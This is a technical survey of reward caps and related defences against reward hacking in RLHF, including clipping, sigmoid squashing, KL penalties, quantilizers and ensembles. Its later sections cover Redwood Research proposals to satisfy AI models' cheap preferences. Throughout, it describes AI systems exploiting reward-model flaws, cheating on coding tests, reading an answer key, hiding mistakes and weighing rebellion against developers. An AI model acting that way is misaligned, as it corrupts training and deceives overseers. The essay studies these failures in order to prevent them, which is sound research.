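In the formulas below, *r* is the score that a reward model gives to an output. Clipping moves any score outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. With limits *a* and *b*, the system receives

min(max(*r*, *a*), *b*)

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of capping that keeps rewards within one standard deviation of the running average score. Because that range moves up as scores improve, it limits sudden jumps but not a slow climb.

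A smooth squash compresses high scores instead of cutting them off. One common choice is the sigmoid,

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r* − *r*₀)))

where *r*₀ is the score of a reference answer to the same question. Reward models use the same formula to compare two outputs, so the system receives the estimated chance that a person would prefer its answer to the reference one. The curve is steepest where the two answers score the same, and it levels off towards 1. Fu and colleagues favour this shape because they consider high scores the most likely to come from flaws in the reward model.

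A flat ceiling, min(*r*, *c*), replaces every score above *c* with *c*. It has no lower limit, so very bad outputs still get very low rewards.

A set point penalises both too little and too much. If *x* is a measured quantity, *t* is its target and *k* is the penalty per unit, the system receives

−*k* × |*x* − *t*|

The number-balancing game that Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave to language models had a similar set point.

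The fifth design charges the system for departing from a trusted policy. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a system produces each possible output, and the trusted one is usually the model as it was before training by reward. If the trusted policy produces an output *y* with probability π₀(*y*) and the new policy produces it with probability π(*y*), the system receives

*r* − β × log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

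The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers call this a KL penalty because the average of the logarithm over the new policy's outputs is the KL divergence. With β at 1, the penalty subtracts 6.9 points each time the system produces an output that has become a thousand times more likely. The penalty isn't strictly a cap, since *r* can still be as large as the reward model makes it.

The table applies the other four designs to the same scores.

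| Score | Clipped to between −5 and 5 | Sigmoid, reference score 0 | Ceiling of 5 | Set point of 5, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −5 | 0.00 | −20 | −25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 3 | −2 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 5 | −5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.00 | 5 | −995 |

Only the set point makes a score of 1,000 worse than a score of 3.

### Sure things and gambles

Squashing rewards with a strictly increasing function, such as the sigmoid, doesn't change which of two outcomes scores higher when both are certain. So best-of-*n*, which keeps only the highest-scoring answer, would choose the same answer with or without squashing.

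Squashing rewards can change which option a system prefers. For example, a system that maximises expected reward might have to choose between 10 points for sure and a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of 1,000 points and otherwise nothing. Without a cap, it would take the gamble, which is worth 50 points on average. With a ceiling of 10, the sure option is still worth 10, but the gamble is worth only 0.5. Under the sigmoid, with a reference score of 0, the sure option is worth almost exactly 1 and the gamble about 0.53.

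A cap matters in reinforcement learning because a system's outputs vary, so training in effect compares average rewards. Without a cap, a trick that works once in twenty tries can earn more on average than steady good work. A cap limits the reward for each success, so the trick has to work nearly every time to match steady good work.

If the trick does become reliable, the sigmoid still gives a higher reward to a score 1,000 points above the reference than to one 10 points above it, but only by about 0.00005. In the 32-bit arithmetic that computers often use, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once a score is about 17 points above the reference, so all higher scores get the same reward.

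Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* applies the same idea to money and computing power instead of training scores. It proposes training AI systems so that each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the last. Such a system would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

One formula with this property gives *x* dollars a value of

1 − e^(−*x*/100)

The sure $40 is then worth 0.33 and the gamble 0.32. No sum is worth more than 1, so the sure $40 also beats a 30 per cent chance of any amount. But it would take a sure $460 or so to match a 99 per cent chance of a limitless sum. Forethought wants to use this kind of risk aversion to make it cheap to pay a misaligned AI system not to rebel, and accepts that the approach won't work on a system that is almost certain to succeed in rebelling.

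### The last fraction of a per cent

A system whose reward is capped can still gain by becoming more certain of reaching the cap. If the cap is 10 and failure earns nothing, a 99 per cent chance of success gives an expected reward of 9.9, and a 99.99 per cent chance gives 9.999. A system that maximises expected reward will choose the second, even if it takes vastly more effort.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrates this with the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom gets 1 point if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. It earns nothing extra for overfilling, but it might keep fetching water in case the cauldron has a leak. A set point on the water level would penalise overfilling, but the broom could still go to great lengths to make sure the level was right.

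As success becomes more likely, the possible gain from further effort shrinks, and even a small penalty for each action can make that effort not worthwhile. If the reward is capped at 10 points and the chance of success is already 99 per cent, only 0.1 points of expected reward remain to be gained. Suppose each extra check halves the chance of failure but carries a penalty of 0.01 points. The first three checks gain 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125 points before the penalty, so they are worth making, but the fourth gains only about 0.006 and isn't. Without the penalty, every check would be worth making because each one still adds a little expected reward.

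But the penalty has to cover whatever the designer wants to limit. *Mild optimization*, a page on the AI alignment site Arbital, warns that a system told to minimise its side effects might push that measure to an extreme too. Even a subtle flaw in the measure could then do damage.

Another approach, called satisficing, is to accept any plan that is good enough, such as any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of painting a car pink. As Arbital points out, this rule allows a modest plan but doesn't require one, because an extreme plan with a 99.999999 per cent chance also passes.

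A system's choice also depends on how its threshold is worded. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* compares 20 paperclips for sure with a 90 per cent chance of a vast number. A system that maximises its chance of getting at least ten must take the sure 20. A system that accepts any option averaging at least ten paperclips can take either.

### Limiting the proxy only

A cap limits the reward a harmful output can earn, but it doesn't reduce the harm. Suppose rewards are capped at 10 and a good answer correctly scores 10. A harmful answer that should score −1,000 might instead score 1,000 because of an error in the reward model. With the cap, both answers earn 10. The system no longer gains by choosing the harmful answer, but it doesn't gain by avoiding it either, so training may settle on whichever is easier to produce.

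A yes-or-no verdict already caps the reward, but AI judges giving such verdicts still accepted a colon as a correct answer. A set point can also hold the wrong quantity steady, as when fullness depends on the volume of food rather than its calories.

Capping can make an accurate reward inaccurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that trades stocks. Its profits are what the owner wants, and a few huge gains or losses can matter more than all the rest. Suppose a strategy earns $1 million on each of 99 days and loses $200 million on the next. It has lost $101 million overall, but if the designer clips each day's reward to between −1 and 1, the strategy scores 98. Researchers clip every change in score to the same range for some older video games, which can help training but makes a jump of 100 points count no more than a jump of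 1.

### Can a capped proxy be safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when pursuing a proxy can't lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

Their main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the designer gives the robot 1 point for each room, as a cap of 1 point per room would, this proxy reward is unhackable because it can treat unequal choices as equal but never ranks a worse choice above a better one.

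If the kitchen is worth 3 points, the same ceiling makes the proxy hackable. The robot earns 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom but only 1 for cleaning the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together. Whether a ceiling is safe therefore depends on how much value it leaves out of the reward.

Random choices make the requirement much stricter. Suppose a robot at place B can either stay or move at random to A or C, with equal probability. The true rewards at A, B and C are 1, 0.4 and 0.1, and a flattened proxy gives 1, 1 and 0. Moving has a higher average true reward than staying, 0.55 against 0.4, but the proxy gives moving an average of 0.5 and staying 1. A cap can therefore discourage good gambles as well as bad ones.

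Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can use any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats every policy as equal. A useful cap on an imperfect proxy will almost never meet either condition. But if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies that don't all behave the same way, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither matches the true reward's ranking nor treats every policy as equal.

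A hackable proxy won't necessarily cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues point out that a proxy for washing dishes would misrank a policy that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty, but a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find such a policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition of hackability, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates formally. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a trusted policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the trusted policy does. By this standard, the robot's capped reward is probably not hackable even when the kitchen is worth 3 points, because a robot with enough time would clean all three rooms.

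### A cap and a KL penalty together

A cap limits how much reward a system can gain from an unfamiliar output, and a KL penalty penalizes the system for producing that output more often. Together they limit how much more likely any output can become.

1. If a system maximises its expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best policy is π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*. Here *Z* is the average of e^(*r*/β) over the trusted policy's outputs, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.
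2. If every reward lies between *m* and *M*, then e^(*r*(*y*)/β) is at most e^(*M*/β), and *Z* is at least e^(*m*/β).
3. Dividing the first by the second shows that π(*y*) / π₀(*y*) is at most e^((*M* − *m*)/β).

Suppose a trusted policy's ordinary answers all score 0, but one output in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 50. With β at 1, the best policy depends heavily on where the reward is capped.

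| Ceiling | Most that any output's probability can multiply | Chance of the exploit under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²¹ | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 485 million | 99.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.015% |

A reward ceiling helps much only if it is low compared with the penalty weight, β. Fu and colleagues used weights of 0.01 and 0.1 in one comparison. With a sigmoid reward, which lies between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.1 limits the increase to a factor of about 22,000. With a weight of 0.01, the limit is about 3 × 10⁴³, which is too high to matter in practice.

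A flat ceiling on the reward is enough for this to work, even without a floor, provided the trusted policy's average reward isn't far below the ceiling. *Z* is never smaller than e raised to that average divided by β, so the average can replace *m* in the formula.

The limit also applies to the total probability of any group of outputs, but it protects only against outputs that the trusted policy almost never produces. If 1 per cent of the trusted policy's outputs are already harmful, a limit of 148 times allows all of the new policy's outputs to be harmful. The limit also restricts excellent outputs that the trusted policy rarely produces. It applies to the best possible policy under the formula, which real training may not reach.

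### Why the penalty can fail by itself

Without a cap, a KL penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls too slowly as its size grows. Specifically, the chance of an error exceeding *t* eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−*at*) for every positive *a*.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the trusted policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the trusted policy. This other policy behaves almost exactly like the trusted one, but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score.

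Suppose the trusted policy's chance of scoring above *t* is 1/*t*³, where *t* is at least 1. A new policy raises this chance to 10/*t* and otherwise keeps the trusted policy's proportions.

| *t* | Chance of a score above *t*, trusted policy | Chance under the new policy | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | About 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | About 15 | 0.15 |
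| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | About 15 | 0.0003 |

The gain stays the same because the new policy produces extreme outputs less often in proportion to their higher scores. The penalty nearly disappears because KL divergence depends mainly on how often the new policy departs from the trusted one and grows only slowly with how unusual each departure is. If the trusted policy's chance of scoring above *t* were e^(−*t*), a lighter tail, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 in all three rows.

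If the extreme scores come from errors, the average reward rises by 15 but the outputs get no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They show it need not happen if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. If true quality also has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise quality to any level.

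Capping the reward for each output prevents rare, extreme scores from dominating the average. With a cap of 100, an output that occurs 0.001 per cent of the time can add at most 0.001 to the average reward, however high its original score. But the cap has to apply before averaging. A system could reach an average of 10 by scoring 1,000 on 1 per cent of its outputs and 0 on the rest. Capping the average at 10 would still give this strategy the maximum reward, while capping each output at 10 would reduce its average to 0.1.

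Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, though one set of random texts gave an ambiguous result. They then searched for sequences that one of the models scored highly. Producing the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

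Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were related to true quality. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers correctly but make large random errors in both directions on mediocre ones. The errors would average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores would still go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores would eventually favour mediocre answers. A ceiling on the reward could stop the selection before that point, but someone would have to know where to set it.

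### Choosing at random from the best trusted actions

A quantilizer directly limits how far its actions depart from trusted behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The quantilizer starts with a set of trusted actions, such as those a person might take, and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability.

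The quantilizer makes each action it keeps at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was, or at most ten times as likely when *q* is 0.1. So if the harm that the proxy misses averages *k* for the trusted actions, it averages at most *k*/*q* for the quantilizer's actions.

Suppose trusted people make a mistake that loses 1,000 points once in every 10,000 actions, for an average hidden loss of 0.1 points per action. The proxy scores of their actions are spread evenly between 0 and 10. In the worst case, the mistakes have the highest proxy scores.

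| Fraction kept (*q*) | Average proxy score | Hidden cost, worst case | Guaranteed average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 5.0 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.14 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 10 | −0.05 |

A system that took the highest-scoring action would make the mistake every time and lose 1,000 points. Keeping about 14 per cent of the actions gives the best guarantee. If fewer are kept, the possible harm grows faster than the proxy score.

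A quantilizer partly resembles a reward cap because, as Skalse and colleagues note, choosing randomly from the best policies is much like giving them all the same value. But a cap doesn't determine which of the tied actions the system takes, so the system might always take the strangest one. A quantilizer samples them in proportion to their probability under a trusted distribution, so strange actions stay fairly rare.

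A common objection to satisficing is that a satisficing system might build a second system that maximises, since that could be a good enough way to do its job. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the trusted actions almost never include building a maximiser.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilization's guarantee requires a limit on how far an action's true value can exceed its proxy score. Suppose drivers occasionally brake hard to avoid a collision, and the proxy measures only speed. A quantilizer that keeps the fastest tenth of their actions may remove the braking altogether. If the effects the proxy doesn't measure can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

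Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee too. If a system keeps the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps, some sequences of actions can become 10¹⁰ times more likely. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps would keep the limit at ten times, but the designer would then need a trusted distribution over whole plans, which is harder to get.

For language models, best-of-*n* gives a similar guarantee. Choosing the best of 100 answers makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as before, the same limit as keeping the top 1 per cent. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the improvement is too small to justify the added risk, and that developers could probably gain more by training a bigger model for longer. A language model trained on human writing also isn't fully trustworthy to begin with, and a quantilizer multiplies any harm the model would already cause.

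## Which reward caps have held outside the conditions they were tuned on?

Some reward caps have kept working when researchers trained for longer or switched to a different language model. Very few experiments have changed the kind of question while the cap was still in use. Most caps apply only during training, so a finished model's results on new kinds of questions are weak evidence that the cap would have worked on them.

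### Clipping in Atari games

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a program that learned to play many Atari games with the same settings. Rewards vary widely between these games. Winning a point in Pong earns 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. Larger rewards cause larger changes to the network, so settings that suit one game can make learning fail in another. The researchers therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, a range they chose to keep learning stable rather than to reflect how much reward was enough.

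An agent with clipped rewards in effect learns to score often rather than to score a lot. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) replaced clipping with Pop-Art, a method that keeps running estimates of the average and spread of the values the network has to predict, and uses them to rescale those values to a standard size.

Removing the clip changed how the agents played. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets as equally valuable, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, yet it scored more in the long run. Both agents considered rewards only a dozen or so seconds ahead, so even with more accurate rewards,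 the Pop-Art agent didn't account for its strategy's lower long-run score.

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games. The median gain was only 0.4 per cent, but the mean gain was 34 per cent because of very large gains on a few games. Clipping discarded a lot of information but did little harm in a typical game. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that counting rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the way many Atari games work. All these tests used Atari games, for which Mnih and colleagues had chosen the clip. Van Hasselt and colleagues did not expect the clip to carry over to other tasks. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later agents that learned from unclipped rewards mostly compressed large values instead.

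Removing a reward clip can do more harm than leaving it in place. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes a single agent trained on all 57 Atari games. Without rescaling, removing the clip cut the agent's median score from about 60 per cent of a human's to close to zero. With rescaling, the score fell only from 110 per cent to 101 per cent.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), deliberately changed the size of the rewards in a simple game called Catch, with twelve runs of each method. At the normal scale, agents with and without Pop-Art rescaling both scored above 0.97. When the researchers multiplied every reward by 1,000, the Pop-Art agent scored 0.996 and the ordinary one 0.002. When they divided every reward by 1,000, both played about as badly as an agent moving at random.

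Rescaling is also a weak reward limit. It reduces the effect of enormous rewards at first, but they soon count as normal.

### Stopping where quality peaks

A designer can instead look for the score above which more reward no longer means better work. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) did this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* with GPT-2, a small language model they trained to write the next line of everyday conversations. They used two rewards. The first, METEOR, measures how closely a reply's wording matches the line a person wrote, and the second checks whether the reply has the same intent, such as asking a question.

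The researchers measured quality by averaging six other automatic scores, three for wording and three for variety. They chose these scores because the average fell when either reward went too high, and didn't try to match what people prefer.

When the researchers trained on one reward at a time, quality rose and then fell, so they could identify the level of each reward at which quality peaked. Those levels changed when they considered both rewards together. The two rewards are correlated, so training on one also changes the other. Each single-reward run finds only the best point along its own path, and the best combination can lie away from both paths.

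Suppose quality is 12*x* + 12*y* − *x*² − *y*² − *xy*, where *x* and *y* are the two rewards, and training on either one raises the other half as fast. In each run, quality then peaks when the reward being trained on reaches about 5.1. Holding both rewards at 5.1 gives a quality of 44, but holding both at 4 gives 48. Quality is lower at 5.1 because the *xy* term makes an excess of one reward more harmful when the other is also high.

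Moskovitz and colleagues found the joint levels by fitting a surface to the quality scores from all their runs and taking its highest point. They then trained new models to hit both levels while staying as close as possible to the original model. The weight on each reward rose when its score was too low and fell, below zero if necessary, when it was too high.

This worked better than training with fixed weights, even after the researchers had used ten runs to choose the best weights. Targets 10 per cent higher or lower gave worse results, as did the levels found for each reward separately. A version that only kept scores from exceeding the levels also did worse, apparently because its training was unstable.

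The researchers tested the cap with the same model, set of conversations and measure of quality they had used to tune it, and changed only the length of training. When they trained for three times as long, quality held up better with the targets than with fixed weights. They also tried adjusting the levels during a single run, based on periodic quality checks. This method could in principle adapt to a change in conditions, but with a real chatbot, people would have to judge its answers repeatedly.

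Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, later tried a threshold of this kind on a model with 7 billion parameters. They found new levels for it by experiment and judged quality with a larger reward model. Training held the score near its threshold, but quality kept changing, which is possible because answers of very different quality can earn the same score.

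### Bounded rewards for language models

Fu and colleagues compared several ways of limiting or rescaling a language model's reward. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on about 33,000 examples. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared Gemma's answers to questions from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark with those Gemma gave before reward training. DeepSeek-V3 also graded Gemma's answers out of ten on MT-Bench, another benchmark.

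| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running average and spread | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid, centred on reference answers | 70.8% | 5.06 |

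The two methods based on a running average did no better than the raw score, probably because that average rises with the scores. The clipped model's answers ended up more than three times as long as the starting model's. Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores also depends on past results, but each new record widens the range, so an extra point raises the rescaled score by less.

The sigmoid's centre was set using the starting model's answers to each question, so it varied between questions but did not change during training. One such answer per question worked about as well as ten.

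A fixed ceiling also helped, and lower ceilings gave more protection. But a ceiling of 5 suits only a particular reward model. If another model scored every ordinary answer at about 100, the ceiling would give all those answers the same reward and the system would learn nothing.

The benchmark questions came from outside the training data, but training had finished by then, so no cap was in use. The second pass through the training data tested the caps better. During that pass, the win rate fell for the method based on the lowest and highest scores but stayed fairly high for the sigmoid.

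Fu and colleagues then used the sigmoid on a second set of conversations with four different language models. They kept the formula but trained new reward models and adjusted the learning rates, so the conditions weren't entirely new. With one common training algorithm, the raw reward eventually drove the win rate of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 to zero, and the sigmoid prevented this. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either reward.

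The sigmoid cap helped less with another algorithm, GRPO. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from about 68 per cent to 52 per cent with the raw reward, and declined to about 62 per cent with the cap. Qwen3-4B did slightly better without the cap, at 84 per cent against 81 per cent.

The sigmoid may also level off too late. The reward model's estimate of how often the system's answers would win was fairly accurate up to about 0.8, but less reliable above that. With one reference answer, a score only 1.4 points above the reference already gives an estimate of 0.8. The curve there still has almost two-thirds of its maximum slope, so training still strongly rewards higher scores. Fu and colleagues could test whether a flat ceiling at 0.8 does better.

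Capping also did little to improve the best model saved during a run. It mainly gave developers more time to stop training before quality fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats early stopping as a separate defence. A developer who can measure quality often enough to stop in time may need the cap less.

A reward can also need a lower limit. *LongR* (2026) trained a model to reason over long documents with a reward that had a maximum of 1 but no minimum. Adding a floor of −1 raised the model's score on the LongBench v2 benchmark from 36.23 to 36.98 per cent. The gain was small, and the comparison covered one model and one benchmark.

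### When reward models disagree

Another kind of cap lowers the reward where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Developers can look for these cases by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and checking where their scores differ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common ways to combine the scores, which are taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose three models score a familiar answer at 4, 5 and 6, and a strange one at 2, 9 and 13. Taking the average favors the strange answer, 8 to 5, but taking the lowest score favors the familiar one, 4 to 2.

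Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five separately pretrained networks. The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best.

Combining reward models improved the answers. When a typical single model picked summaries of Reddit posts, its choices beat the original system's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an average of five models that shared the same pretraining, and 90 per cent for an average of five separately pretrained models. A plain average usually did about as well as more cautious rules that penalise disagreement between models, so most of the benefit seems to have come from cancelling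 out individual errors.

Using an ensemble did not remove errors that all its models shared. In the chatbot data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the non-preferred answers were lists. After training with an ensemble, about half the system's answers were lists. Summaries roughly doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers.

Reward models can agree closely and still be badly wrong. Suppose five models each learned to add between 0.9 and 1.1 points for every extra 50 words in a summary. They would score a 1,000-word summary between 16.2 and 19.8 points above a 100-word one. Even the smallest of these differences is a huge reward for length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement between models signals uncertainty well near the line between good and bad answers, but poorly far from the training data, where the models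 may extrapolate in the same way.

### Penalties for leaving the data

Dai and colleagues measured unfamiliarity more directly. They trained their reward model both to score answers and to predict the next token in its training data. If the system produces a token that the data doesn't support at that point, their method gives it the lowest possible value, while supported tokens keep their normal value. Since a language model gives nearly every token at least a tiny probability, a practical version needs a cut-off below which a token counts as unsupported.

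Unsupported tokens were a useful sign that the small reward model was more likely to disagree with the larger one. The two models agreed in 75.91 per cent of comparisons on answers without unsupported tokens, but in only 58.10 per cent on answers that contained them, which is not far above chance.

In training, the penalty kept unsupported tokens rare, and quality rose steadily with small reward models of three different sizes. Final quality was higher than with a threshold, a KL penalty or an ensemble of four reward models. The KL penalty could fail even when the system stayed closer to its starting point, possibly because the reward model's data extended much further from that point in some directions than in others.

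Dai and colleagues did not test unfamiliar prompts. They point out that such a prompt may have no supported answer, so the penalty would not steer the system toward any answer. Their main results also depend on a larger reward model's judgement, which is more consistent than people's.

### Fixed, moving and tightening caps

Fu and colleagues provide the best comparison of fixed and moving caps because they tested both with the same model and data. Their results favour a standard that doesn't follow the trained system's recent scores. The Atari results support moving standards for a different purpose, to keep learning steady when the size of genuine rewards changes.

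A cap that tightens on unfamiliar answers has an advantage over both fixed caps, which still give full reward to a strange answer that reaches the cap. Dai and colleagues' results support this, but they compared their penalty with a threshold, not a sigmoid. Fu and colleagues didn't test a penalty for unsupported tokens. It is therefore unclear whether the penalty or the sigmoid works better, or whether combining them would help.

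Most of the newer methods also try to reduce the influence of doubtful scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes lowering the reward when reward models disagree or human ratings vary widely. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives less weight to scores estimated to be unreliable, and reports less reward hacking across three preference datasets. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) samples answers that the reward model scores highly, then trains the model to score them lower while still matching people's comparisons.

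Other researchers try to improve the reward model so that it needs less capping. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) splits the reward into separate factors, which makes it easier to suppress misleading ones such as length. It reports better results under distribution shift.

In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), researchers use primary-school maths problems to train a penalty for unusual answers. They then use the penalty to help choose answers to harder maths problems and to a broad range of reasoning tasks.

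This test is demanding because good answers to a new kind of question may look unusual too. Suppose a good answer scores 8 and a bad one scores 10. On familiar questions, the penalty for looking unusual might take 1 point from the good answer and 4 from the bad one, so the good answer wins 7 to 6. On a new subject, if both look equally unusual and lose 4 points each, the bad answer wins 6 to 4.

The experiment selects from answers the model has already written, so the model can't learn to get around the penalty. To test whether it would learn to, researchers would have to tune the penalty on one subject, then train the model on another subject with the penalty in place.

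## Can an AI model's wish for reward be satisfied?

It may be possible to satisfy a model's wish for reward, but only one early experiment has tried, and its model may have learned to react to certain words in its instructions. A wish here means a steady tendency to choose whatever brings about some outcome, whether or not the model feels anything. Reward caps limit the signal that shapes a model during training, whereas researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose limiting the model's own pursuit of reward by giving it enough of what it seems to want.

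### Paying a model to cooperate

In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Alex Mallen argues that training may give AI models unintended preferences, and that developers could grant some of them while giving up almost nothing. For example, a model might want a grader to give its work a high score. If developers withhold the score, the model has a reason to cheat or hide its mistakes. Developers would give up much more by granting a wish to influence future versions of the model, because they would lose some control.

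Mallen compares an AI's easily satisfied preferences to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive. It does no harm in people who have enough to eat, but almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to get food. A hungry dog may work harder for treats while its trainer is watching, but hunger makes it less helpful when it is out of sight or finds spilled food. Mallen expects safety research done by AIs to be more like the second case, because people often can't check how good the work is.

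There is some evidence that frustrated models behave worse. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model expressed more frustration, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. But rejection is also evidence that the model's current approach isn't working, and it might cheat for that reason alone. The experiment didn't test whether giving the model a good score would stop the cheating.

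Mallen's procedure for finding the right payment has five steps:

1. Choose a typical task and a neutral outcome, such as an average score, for when developers catch the model misbehaving.
2. Let the model name the cheap outcome it wants most.
3. Offer it either a guaranteed payment or a 99 per cent chance of that outcome, with the neutral outcome otherwise.
4. Adjust the payment until the model is roughly indifferent between the two.
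5. In deployment, give the model that payment as long as it appears to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the model and the outcome it wants most is worth 1, the payment is worth 0.99. Undermining the developers to get the full 1 is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99 per cent. A higher percentage in step 3 would make the model safer but leave it less to gain from good work.

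Mallen tried a simplified version on Claude Opus 4.6, after showing it a draft of the proposal. The model could choose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for good work, or a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In the first attempt it chose the donation, but Mallen had accidentally made that option at least as good as the other. In the second, without the mistake, the model declined to choose and denied having such preferences. So the trial didn't find a point of indifference. The model may have had no such preference, or it may have expected developers to disapprove of one.

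The procedure also works only for wishes that developers can grant separately on each task. If a model wants them to store its weights permanently, they can't honestly offer this repeatedly on different terms, because they will either store the weights or not.

### Giving the model a wish that is easy to satisfy

A model may cheat on coding tests only because training strengthened habits that happened to earn reward. It would then have no general wish to score well, and so nothing to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* therefore proposes giving the model a suitable wish before reinforcement learning begins.

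The wish is to score well on the current task, under whatever scoring rule the developers describe. If the model then cheats during training, the researchers hope the training will strengthen this wish and not a more dangerous one, such as a wish for power. They named the idea after a dam's spillway, which safely releases excess water.

The researchers want the model to care about the score its work would get under the scoring rule, whether or not anyone records it, just as a student can be proud of earning an A even if the teacher writes down the wrong letter. Developers could then satisfy the model's wish in deployment by telling it that it will get the maximum score of 1 whatever it does.

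Even a weak preference for honesty can decide what a model does when honest and cheating programs get the same score. Suppose a coding task has a faulty test that gives an honest program 0 and a cheating one 1, and the model values honesty at 0.1. In training, the cheating program is worth 1 to the model and the honest one 0.1, so the model prefers to cheat. In deployment, both programs score 1, so the honest one is worth 1.1 and the model prefers it.

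The researchers haven't fully settled whether the promise should have conditions. Their suggested prompt guarantees the model a high score as long as it faithfully attempts its tasks, but also describes the scoring function as unconditional. A condition would discourage dangerous behaviour, but they point out that it might also encourage the model to make its actions look harmless, whether or not they are.

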